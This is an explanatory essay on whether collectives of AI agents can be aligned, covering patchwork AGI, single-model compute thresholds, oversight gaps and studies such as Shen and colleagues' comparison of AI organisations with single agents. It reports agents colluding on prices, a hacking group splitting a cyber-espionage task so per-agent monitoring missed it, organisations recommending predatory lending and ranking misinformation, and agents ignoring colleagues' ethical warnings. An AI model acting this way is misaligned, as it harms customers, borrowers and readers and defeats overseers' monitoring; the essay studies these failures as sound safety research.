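# Whether a Collective of AI Systems Can Be Aligned, and What Incomplete Alignment Would Mean

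## AI collectives, and thresholds written for single systems

An AI collective is a group of AI agents whose actions depend on one another because the agents exchange messages, share a memory, use the same resources or run on the same underlying model. Each individual agent in the group is a member. Organisations already use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and those agents are starting to deal with other agents, some of which belong to strangers. Most techniques for making AI safe, and the best-known legal limits on it, apply to one system at a time. It is an open question whether they still work when a group acts.

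*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. A large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text) plans the next step in a task, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and plans again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its text into actions and the results back into text. More software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, files and memory. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, because it does not loop. The definition does not depend on any view about machine minds, because an agent "plans" if it produces the sort of output that we would call planning in a person.

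Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what the people it answers to want. Control is those people's practical power over the system. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Corrigibility is the system's own disposition to let people correct it, change it or switch it off without resisting. A system can have one of these properties without another. People still control a badly aligned system while the off switch works and somebody is watching. They can also lose control of a perfectly corrigible system if it takes ten thousand actions an hour and nobody can tell which of them to stop.

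### What makes a group a collective

*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), an Australian government introduction to the subject, counts any system in which two or more AI agents interact as a multi-agent system. This threshold is low, but some large groups still don't meet it. For example, a developer may run a million copies of one model, each in its own session with its own customer. If nothing that one copy does reaches another, the copies are not a collective.

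Copies of a model share weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Whether it makes sense to count the copies as a collective depends on what they are doing. Two copies handling unrelated tasks are unconnected. If the same two copies bid in one auction, it makes sense to count them as a collective, because their bids combine to set the price and each bid is a good guide to the other, even if the copies never communicate.

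At the other end, a collective becomes hard to distinguish from a single system made of parts. Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives* separates the two by how the parts are trained. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do.) The modules of a single AGI are trained together towards one objective, while the members of what Ngo calls a collective AGI are trained individually and cooperate because it benefits them. Each member is generally capable alone, can swap roles with the others and might have large goals of its own. Ngo distinguishes both from Comprehensive AI Services, the researcher Eric Drexler's picture of many AI services, each handling its own kind of task, that work together.

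In a comment under the essay, a reader proposes a cruder test, which is to cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether both still behave purposefully. The reader doubts that the border between one system and two is sharp, and today's agents support this doubt. Many products have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job and hands the pieces to sub-agents. A sub-agent cut off from the orchestrator would finish its piece and then have nothing to do, which places it between a module and an independent agent, but closer to a module.

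The same comment grades how much two AIs can have in common, from bit-for-bit identity, through the same network with separate memories and networks with a common ancestor, to entirely different designs. The grading matters because members that share more tend to act alike. Members are synchronised when they act alike or in step, and there are several ways for that to happen:

- They run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the developer of the Claude models, includes a swarm in which 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
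- They have the same context, meaning the same instructions, tools and documents, so that a mistake by one is likely to be a mistake by all.
- They have a channel, such as a forum, a common memory or an orchestrator that gives all of them orders.
- They meet the same thing in their surroundings. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, points to a company's shared code repository or a much-visited website, where one feature could tip every agent that reads it into the same bad behaviour.

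Closing the communication channel does not always stop agents from acting in step. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game as rival sellers with identical costs, each set to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny, using only the public listings.

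### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues), a Google DeepMind paper published in December 2025 and since revised, argues that general capability may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which is general on its own. The agents would have complementary skills and tools, so the network as a whole could do what a general intelligence does. The paper calls this patchwork AGI. Much other writing about AGI assumes that it will arrive as one system from one laboratory, which can then test it before release.

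Their example is a group of four agents that can produce a financial analysis none of them can produce alone. Agent A takes the request and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C pulls revenue and income figures out of the filings, and Agent D, which can run code, looks for trends in those figures. Agent A then writes the summary.

The reasons to expect this on a larger scale are mostly economic. A frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and a market of specialized agents develops. Common protocols let these agents find and hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues name two, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which connect agents to tools and to each other. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and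 the risk will fall, but if the cost drops to nearly nothing, the network could become dense faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

They see more than one route from network to AGI. Skills might accumulate slowly, or an orchestrator that assigns tasks and tools better might bring the change about abruptly with the same members. Agents might also borrow or buy skills from each other without an orchestrator. People could supply missing pieces, and the result would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, so long as the agents set the objectives and the people did narrow jobs on request.

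Because of this, it may happen without anyone noticing. A laboratory can run tests on one model, but a patchwork might not emerge at any single moment. The revised paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters in the traffic between agents. It adds that if the growth is continuous, a fixed threshold will need to be supplemented by tracking trends. The safeguard it proposes, a supervised market in which the agents trade, depends on this monitoring.

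The hypothesis rests on argument and on analogy with firms and markets, and the financial example is weaker evidence than it seems. Agent A cannot do the analysis alone because its designer gave search to B, document parsing to C and code execution to D. If A had all three tools, the other agents might have nothing to add. A patchwork is interesting only if it has skills that no single available model has, and single models have been gaining missing skills quickly. Tomašev and colleagues report that most models could complete software tasks of under three hours. METR, an organisation that measures this, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

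The economic half of the argument holds up better. Even if one model could do everything, buyers would still prefer to pay less for most tasks. The revision also allows members to be copies of one base model, which can communicate at very high bandwidth and are less likely to conflict. That brings the hypothesis closer to Ngo's collective of similar generalists, which gains more from numbers and organisation than from complementary skills.

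### Formal thresholds and what they count

If a capability can belong to a group of AI systems, it matters what the existing limits measure. The phrase "single-system threshold" has no established definition, and could reasonably mean either a formal threshold or an oversight threshold. A formal threshold is a limit that a law or developer sets on one model's computing power or capability. An oversight threshold is the point at which oversight designed for one system no longer covers what many systems do together.

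The best-known formal threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as it stood in July 2026, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission says the number is meant to capture the most advanced models.

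California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that amount of computation, including later fine-tuning. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, through "a single incident involving a frontier model".

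Both thresholds apply to the computation used to train a single model. Suppose three firms each train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and then connect the three. Their combined training comes to 2.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold, but no single model exceeds it. The number of copies in use makes no difference either, since copying a model requires no further training. The Commission could still designate one of the three models because of its impact, but the designation would apply to that model and not to the collective.

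Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds by capability instead of computing power, but these thresholds also apply to single models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, list levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each. Senate Bill 53 requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a framework of this kind, including the thresholds they use to judge whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

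According to Anderson, testing follows the same pattern. He looked through system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and found some basic tests of multi-agent capability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The only other multi-agent test he found was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. These tests measure what groups do, and setting a score at which the developer must hold back would be a further step.

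The European code of practice comes closest to covering groups of AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *A wakeup call for governance of multiagent AI interactions* welcomed it as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of agents interacting. The sources of risk that a developer must consider include "colluding" with other AI systems, conflict or poor coordination with them, and the ability to run many instances in parallel. The code also defines a model to include all the versions that together make up the risk. A developer who signs the code therefore has grounds to test a swarm of copies of its own model.

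However, the code's safety chapter explicitly applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", and its risk tiers grade the risk that stems from a model. If a collective combines models from four companies, each company has reason to consider only its own models, and none has to assess the collective as a whole.

There are sensible reasons for setting thresholds for individual models. Senate Bill 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department should consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does fairly well on all of these criteria. A test based on collectives would do very badly, because a collective may form after release, combine parts with different owners, and change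 its membership within a week. The legislators did recognise a related gap, writing in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

### Where oversight of one system stops covering many

Nobody can state the oversight threshold as a number in the same way, because it depends on the overseer as much as on the agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on governing economies of agents, locates this threshold in the gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form. That gap can arise in at least three places.

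One is the division of a task among agents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the operation into subtasks and passed these to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the operation because each subtask looked harmless. He cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor fails against attacks of this kind if it reads one agent's record at a time. As far as he knows, every monitoring scheme now in use works this way.

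Volume is another. If a reviewer can check 200 actions a day and each agent takes 20 worth checking, the reviewer can fully cover ten agents. With 500 agents, the reviewer can check only 2% of those actions, even though no individual agent is harder to oversee. Reid and colleagues include this among the failures they expect, describing it as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

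The third is ownership, around which Reid and colleagues organise their report. An organisation that governs every agent can stop them all. When several organisations bring agents into a shared marketplace under agreed rules, each can stop only its own. On the open internet, there may be nobody with authority over the other agents.

A formal threshold and an oversight threshold can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same systems. One very large model doing one job under close supervision exceeds the formal threshold, though its overseers can easily oversee it. A few hundred small models that trade with each other across companies may all fall below every formal threshold, yet be more than anyone can oversee. GTG-1002 shows that the number of systems need not be large, since a clever division of the work achieved what might otherwise have taken many of them.

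### What pooling can add

Warnings about collectives often concern abilities that only the group has. *New report multi agent risks from advanced AI*, a summary of a 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues, lists "emergent agency" as a risk factor, meaning qualitatively new goals or capabilities that arise from collections of agents. Ordinary probability explains some of what looks like emergence, though, and working out how much is useful.

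Take a task at which one agent succeeds 10% of the time. If n agents try it independently and one success is enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^n

If seven agents each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. Seven is the smallest number of agents for which this chance exceeds one half. If the seven are perfectly synchronised, so that they all make the same attempt in the same way, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 10%. Real groups fall in between. If the seven are synchronised half of the time and independent the other half, the chance is 31%.

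Suppose a regulator sets the danger threshold at a 50% success rate on some dangerous task. Each of the seven agents is well below the threshold, but if they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is above it. The same would be true of unconnected copies of one agent, or of a single agent making seven attempts, provided the attempts really differed. A simple remedy is to test with as many attempts as an attacker could make. The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise a success and that failures have no consequences. A working exploit is easy to recognise, but six failed break-ins may well alert the defender before the seventh.

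Communication helps by preventing duplication. If a flaw sits in one of ten files and each agent has time to search one file, seven agents that each pick a file at random find the flaw 52% of the time. Seven that first agree to search different files find it 70% of the time. This sort of pooling can't do better, because the chance that at least one member succeeds is never greater than the sum of the members' separate chances, here seven times 10%. To exceed that sum, members have to make one another better at the task.

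Complementary skills do that. Suppose a job has four steps, with a different specialist for each, and each specialist completes its own step 90% of the time and any other step 10% of the time. A specialist working alone completes the job with probability 0.9 × 0.1^3, or about 0.09%, and the four specialists' separate chances add up to less than half a percent. If each does its own step, the group completes the job with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%. The patchwork hypothesis relies on this effect, and a safety test of reasonable size would not reveal it by having one specialist attempt the job repeatedly.

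### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic compared agents that could communicate with agents that could not, which bears on which of these effects present-day collectives show. It gave 45 agents their own virtual machines, a shared forum, and the same prompt to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. The agents in the comparison group had no contact with one another, and each was assigned its own section of the code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview.

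The 45 coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text used to measure a model's output), or nearly ten flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

Much of the difference comes from where the agents searched. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core directories of each project. The coordinated agents could search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core, the coordinated agents found about 133, or about five per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on that basis.

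The difference between five and three is not good evidence of a real advantage for the coordinated agents. The figures come from one run of each method and depend on dividing by an imprecise "roughly half", and luck alone could move a count of 21 by four or five in either direction. Still, "comparable" slightly understates the gap, especially since the figure of five includes tokens the coordinated agents spent elsewhere.

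The nature of the task explains why the rates were so close. A flaw of this kind usually sits in a particular stretch of code, and an agent that reads that stretch can find it without help. If one agent misses a bug, the others' work doesn't suffer. The forum could improve the choice of where to look, and it allowed some specialisation, as the coordinated agents built themselves tools and settled into particular kinds of flaw. Restricting the count to the core directories removes most of the benefit of choosing where to look. Similarly, the seven agents that divided up the files were no better at reading code than before.

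Anthropic also calls the methods complementary, since they had only 12 finds in common. The overlap is small mainly because the independent agents found only 21 flaws. The coordinated agents found 12 of those 21, plus around 120 others in the same core code.

So the collective found far more in total, but there is no clear sign that it exceeded the sum of its members in the area both groups searched. A third group of 45 agents, free to search anywhere with the same budget but no forum, would have helped settle this. Without it, nobody can say how much of what the collective found outside the core came from coordination and how much from permission to look there. The quality of the members clearly mattered a lot, since a coordinated swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, which Anthropic also tried, found 41.

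Results were worse where members had to build on each other's work. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to write a text-based fantasy game, and every game was bad. The share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared version fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and kept getting its changes merged. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference.

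Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated groups to eventually overtake uncoordinated search. Anderson thinks real attacks, such as the one OpenAI's agents carried out on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, already gain more from coordination than a bug hunt does. An attacker with many agents can do more before the defenders respond, and the agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for, linking weaknesses that separate agents would have left unconnected. Testing this would require a task with linked steps and equal token budgets for the coordinated and uncoordinated groups, and Anthropic's bug hunt had neither.

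## What it means for a collective to be aligned

A collective that can do more than its members is only dangerous if it does the wrong things. The obvious way to prevent this is to align every member. Whether that would be enough depends partly on what it means to call a collective aligned, which could be any of three claims:

- Every member is aligned when considered apart from the others.
- The joint outcome is good for the people the collective answers to.
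- The collective behaves as an aligned agent would, meaning that the members' combined behaviour is what one aligned agent would do with all of their information and powers.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a factory boiler has a safety valve and a software shut-off, and the factory asks two agents to cut unnecessary costs. The machinery agent removes the valve because the shut-off makes it redundant. On the same day, the software agent removes the shut-off because the valve makes it redundant. With neither device in place, the boiler bursts. Both agents are aligned, and either would have kept its own device if it had known what the other was doing. But the outcome is terrible, and a single aligned agent in charge of both devices would not have removed them both.

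A collective can produce a good outcome without being aligned. Suppose a company takes advice from two purchasing agents, each with a hidden bias towards a different supplier. Each invents faults in the other supplier's product, but the invented faults happen to cancel out, and the company buys the better product. Neither agent is aligned, and an aligned adviser would not have invented any faults.

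Finally, a clinic might use a drafting agent that makes up sources when it can't find any, and a checking agent that rejects drafts on any excuse it can find. The drafter can't publish without the checker's approval, and the checker has to justify each rejection from the documents. Together they produce careful, honest advice. They recommend the medicine the evidence favours, and the patient has a reaction nobody could have foreseen. The members are unaligned and the outcome is bad, but an aligned agent would have given the same advice.

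*Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues for deliberately building collectives like the clinic's. Human organisations separate duties because they don't assume that everyone is reliable. Designers of AI collectives can enforce this separation by controlling what information each agent sees. The paper tested a system on an impossible task, writing a literature review from raw search transcripts. Over five rounds, the system went from trying to fabricate the review to refusing and suggesting alternatives. This is weak evidence, especially because the system also seems to have drafted the paper, but it illustrates how a collective's structure might compensate for unreliable members.

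The third claim gives the most useful definition of "collective alignment". It counts a collective as aligned if its joint behaviour serves the people it answers to across the situations it is likely to meet, whether or not each member is aligned. Outcomes depend too much on luck to define collective alignment, and a definition based on each member's alignment would leave out how the members combine.

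### The argument from aligned members

The hope that aligning the members will be enough rests on an argument like this:

1. Every member of the collective is aligned.
2. The collective does nothing except what its members do.
3. If each member's actions serve the people they answer to, the members' combined actions serve those people too.
4. Therefore, the collective is aligned.

The second premise holds, since no extra agent beyond the members removed the boiler's valve. The third premise fails because it treats alignment as compositional, meaning that a collective has the property whenever all its members have it. Lacking internet access is compositional, because if no member has any route to the internet, the group has none either. Costing less than a dollar to run is not, because ten agents that cost 90 cents each cost nine dollars together. Alignment is like cost because the effect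 of one member's action can depend on what the others do. For example, removing the valve is harmless if the shut-off stays.

Someone could defend the third premise by using a stricter definition of "aligned" in the first, so that a member counts as aligned only if it acts well given everything the other members are doing. The machinery agent would then not count as aligned, and the inference from aligned members to an aligned collective would look much more plausible. But nobody has shown that today's agents are aligned in this stricter sense. In experiments, an aligned member is usually just a model that has been through its developer's alignment training. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, starts with such models and asks how much of their alignment carries over to a team. The argument seems persuasive because it supports the first premise with evidence of alignment in this weaker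 sense, then relies on the stricter sense in the third.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, gives a mechanism for the failure. Alignment affects how an agent responds to its input, but when agents speak in turn, each agent's input depends on who spoke earlier. The paper reports that reordering the roles produced large changes in the result, even though every agent was instructed to follow the same norms.

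Adding aligned members to a collective does not reliably improve it, and may make it worse. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents, varied how many were instructed to behave in an aligned way, and scored each group on an index of "collective pathology", which includes behaviors such as suppressing dissent. Groups with more aligned agents showed much less pathology in English but more in Japanese. The Japanese result was weaker (p = 0.038, against p < 0.0001 for English). When Fukui repeated the test on three families of models, the English benefit held for all of them, while the Japanese reversal depended on the model. Because he varied the agents' instructions and not their training, the results do not show that alignment training backfires in Japanese.

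### How consistent members can reach an inconsistent verdict

Alignment is vague, but the same failure occurs with logical consistency, which is much easier to define. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. Even if each judge is consistent, a majority can accept each requirement while a different majority rejects liability. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

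This also applies to agents that vote. Suppose three agents look after an online service and have to decide whether to take it down to install a patch. They all accept the rule that they should install the patch if the fault is dangerous and the patch works, and otherwise leave the service alone.

| | Is the fault dangerous? | Does the patch work? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
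| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every row except the last is consistent. The collective holds that the fault is dangerous, that the patch works, and that it should not install the patch. Together, these judgments contradict the rule that all three agents accept. No agent has lied or reasoned badly. Only Agent A belongs to both of the majorities that accept the premises.

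This contradiction isn't rare. If each agent is independently and equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two premises, the contradiction arises in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9% of the time. It requires one agent to accept both premises, another to accept only the first, and the third to accept only the second, and there are six ways to assign those views. Real agents' views are not random, so the figure only gives a sense of scale.

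Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgments can guarantee a collective verdict that is complete (it takes a side on every question), consistent and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from the rest) while also meeting these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of views, so long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
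- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the rule treats every proposition in the same way, and the verdict on each depends only on how the members judged that one.

The proof for three members starts from the table, in which two agents accept that the fault is dangerous, two accept that the patch works, and two accept that the collective should not install it. Anonymity means that it can't matter which two agents accept a proposition, and systematicity means that the collective must treat all three propositions the same way, so it must accept them all or reject them all. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself, as above. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that it should install the patch. But installing is right only if the fault is dangerous, which the collective has rejected. The theorem covers groups of two or more,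 provided that the questions include two independent propositions and their combination.

A collective can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions, and designers of AI collectives often do so without noticing. Letting an orchestrator make the final decision breaks anonymity. The collective's verdict will be as consistent as the orchestrator's judgments, but the other agents' judgments may have no effect. The collective can instead vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, which breaks systematicity. It would then install the patch even though two of its three members oppose doing so. It can also require a larger majority and accept that some questions will go unanswered. According to List and Pettit, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees consistency when there are k questions. With three questions and three agents, that means unanimity. The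 agents here aren't unanimous on any question, so the collective would have no view on any of them.

The remaining way to avoid inconsistent results is for members to disagree less. If an odd number of members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no, majority voting always gives a consistent result because it matches the views of the middle member. Agents that share a model and a context will often meet this condition because they agree on almost everything, but then no member objects to the mistakes they share. Members can also agree for a worse reason, conformity, which is the tendency to adopt the position they see most others hold.

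The dilemma has limited force as an argument about AI safety. It concerns judgments rather than values, it arises only for some combinations of views, and most agent products today use an orchestrator instead of voting. A contradictory verdict also doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. The theorem does show that the way a group combines its members' views can make the group lack a desirable property that every member has, even if no member has a defect for a developer to find and fix.

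### AI organisations against single agents

The most detailed evidence on whether real models lose alignment in groups comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic. They define an AI organisation as a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. They gave the same 12 tasks to organisations and to single agents running on the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1.

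Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns email one another and a communication director writes the final proposal. Each task is a client's request for advice, modelled on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. One resembles Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The single agent received a list of the consultancy's roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal, which makes the comparison fairer. A panel of seven AI models scored each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethics score came from a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, so strictly speaking it measures how well a proposal follows the developer's specification.

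The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager splits up the work and coders approve one another's code. The first was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles and gets as many views as possible, using data in which false articles tend to attract more views. The second was to write a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. For both tasks, the researchers ran the finished code and directly measured the share of recommended articles that were misinformation and the share of sepsis cases missed.

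On average, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. One of the widest gaps was in the loan task, where a bank wants to raise consumer lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include lower-income households and minority communities who extend their loans and pay late fees. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. In one example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed products to improve customers' financial health. The organisation recommended finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, offering loans that naturally lead to refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

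Refusals account for about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organisations. A single agent that refuses gets top marks for ethics, so Shen and colleagues compared the scores with and without refusals. Across the ten consultancy tasks, the single agents led by 2.92 points on the original seven-point scale, and by 2.27 after the researchers removed every refusal. Crowdworkers also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them, and gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the organisations 0.38. The crowdworkers weren't ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, but a difference of that size would be hard to explain by the quirks of AI graders.

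The business scores deserve more suspicion because, under the rubric, they depend on whether a proposal addresses the client's problem instead of switching to an easier or more ethical one. An agent therefore loses business marks for declining to exploit poor borrowers. At least in the consultancy, "more effective but less aligned" to some extent reflects the same behavior counted in both scores.

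### What went wrong inside the organisations

From reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues conclude that dividing the work made agents more likely to miss ethical problems that a single agent would catch. A manager agent split each task into pieces, and any constraint it didn't write into a piece tended to get lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering their purpose. The single agent saw the whole problem and almost always discussed the ethics.

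In the news task, one member of a software team wrote a document stating that the system should minimise misinformation, but another member wrote code that ranked articles higher if they had higher misinformation scores. Of the top 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent that had built a penalty for misinformation into its formula. Both were far above the task's 5% limit. No member of the team kept track of whether the finished product met the ethical goal.

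This may not be a moral failure. The ranking is labelled a priority score in the code, and ordering articles by how likely they are to be false would make sense for a list of articles to check. Perhaps one agent built a queue for moderators and the team used it as a list of recommendations. Shen and colleagues accept that failures of capability can cause failures of alignment. The result is the same for readers of the news site, but the remedy may differ. Better communication would fix a mix-up, but it might not stop an agent that was knowingly chasing views.

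Sometimes a member noticed the problem, but it made little difference. In the consultancy, agents working on narrow tasks ignored emails from agents who raised ethical concerns, then left those agents out of later emails. If some agents refused to take part, the rest carried on without them, whereas refusal by an agent working alone would have ended the work. Other agents kept an unethical suggestion and just added a caveat. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness, because a model that has learned to accommodate users also accommodates other agents.

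The problem in the software team was that agents deferred to one another. A coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for ranking to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and signed off. The paper's introduction refers to experiments showing that adding reviews doesn't close the gap, but the paper reports no such experiments, so the evidence against review consists of transcripts like these.

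Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that structure had only slight effects. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics made a clear difference, and the choice of model mattered far more than structure. These results are in tension with the position paper's claim that safety depends on how agents interact and not on their alignment. The two can be partly reconciled, because the order in which agents speak is different from who reports to whom.

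### Whether the members were to blame

One objection is that the members of these organisations may never have been well aligned, and working in a group exposed it. An agent that ignores a colleague's warning about predatory lending has itself done something wrong. On this view, a collective of well-aligned members may well be aligned, and the solution is to train better members.

Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety when acting as an agent. They asked whether the better model made everyone more cautious by the same amount, or whether it shrank the difference between organisations and single agents. The differences, on the scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

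| Setting | Ethics deficit of organisations, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 | Business lead of organisations, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

Evidence from the first two settings mostly supports the objection. With a better model, the ethics deficit nearly disappeared, although the consultancy still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores on two of its tasks. The organisations' business lead also disappeared, which supports the suspicion that much of it came from a willingness to do harm.

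In the news task, however, the better model improved single agents and organisations equally, so the gap between them did not close. A plausible reason is that the ethical problem in that task is spread across several pieces of code. In the loan task, the problem is plain from the client's request, so any member that reads the request can object. If the harm only appears when someone puts the pieces together, better values in each member won't help unless some member looks at the whole. This explanation is a guess based on three settings, and the sepsis task, where the gap did close, is some evidence against it.

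The results also varied by developer. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1 did, while the two OpenAI models in the study generally did not. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone, so its scores had little room to fall in an organisation. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its single agents were more effective than its organisations. Because Anthropic's constitution is a questionable standard for another company's models, Shen and colleagues also graded the OpenAI models against a rubric drawn from OpenAI's published specification, and found differences on only some tasks. Both Opus models date from 2025, and the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

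*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) offers further evidence that a model's role can change its behaviour. It reports that GPT-5 fully carried out hazardous tasks more than two and a half times as often when it took instructions from another model as when it worked alone. But the model giving the instructions was more permissive than GPT-5, so the increase is partly due to that model's influence rather than to GPT-5's role.

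The objection is right that better members help, sometimes enormously. But it holds only if "aligned" is meant in the demanding sense, that a member behaves well in whatever group it joins. Opus 4.1 had a perfect average ethics score on the loan task when it worked alone, and no test of it alone would have revealed the weakness. Even if every failure of a collective were some member's fault, a developer would still have to run the members together to find it. The boiler case also suggests that some failures are no particular member's fault, unless an aligned agent has a duty to check with every other agent before it acts.

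### What kind of agent a collective is

All of this assumes that one can say what the collective is and whom it answers to. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that even whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference used to judge it. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that each property usually thought essential to agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference, so agency as a whole must be measured that way too. If they are right, it is natural to go further and say that one collective can be both aligned and misaligned, depending on what kind of agent one takes it to be.

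In Anthropic's pricing game, rival sellers matched one another's prices to the penny. Whether they were aligned depends on whether the agent is each seller or the whole group. Each seller served its owner well by keeping prices up, but the group looks like a cartel that overcharges its customers. The Shen study has the same ambiguity, because the consultancy gave the bank roughly what it asked for. The consultancy was misaligned with Anthropic's specification, and probably with the borrowers' interests, but arguably not with its client.

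This view is partly correct, but it doesn't make alignment a matter of taste. Most of the disagreement about the sellers disappears once one specifies which agents count as part of the collective and which people it should serve. Whether these sellers serve their owners and whether the group serves its customers are different questions, and both have answers. Shen and colleagues found that the single agent and the organisation behaved differently even though they had the same client and the same underlying model, and that difference remains whichever frame one chooses. Someone who thinks a consultancy should serve only its client would call the difference an improvement.

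Evidence can settle the part of the dispute that is about prediction. If one seller's costs fell, a single agent that controlled every seller would send most of the business to that seller, while separate sellers would each try to keep their own customers. If the more expensive sellers gave up sales without trying to keep them, it would make sense to treat the group as one agent, whereas matching prices alone can't distinguish the two cases.

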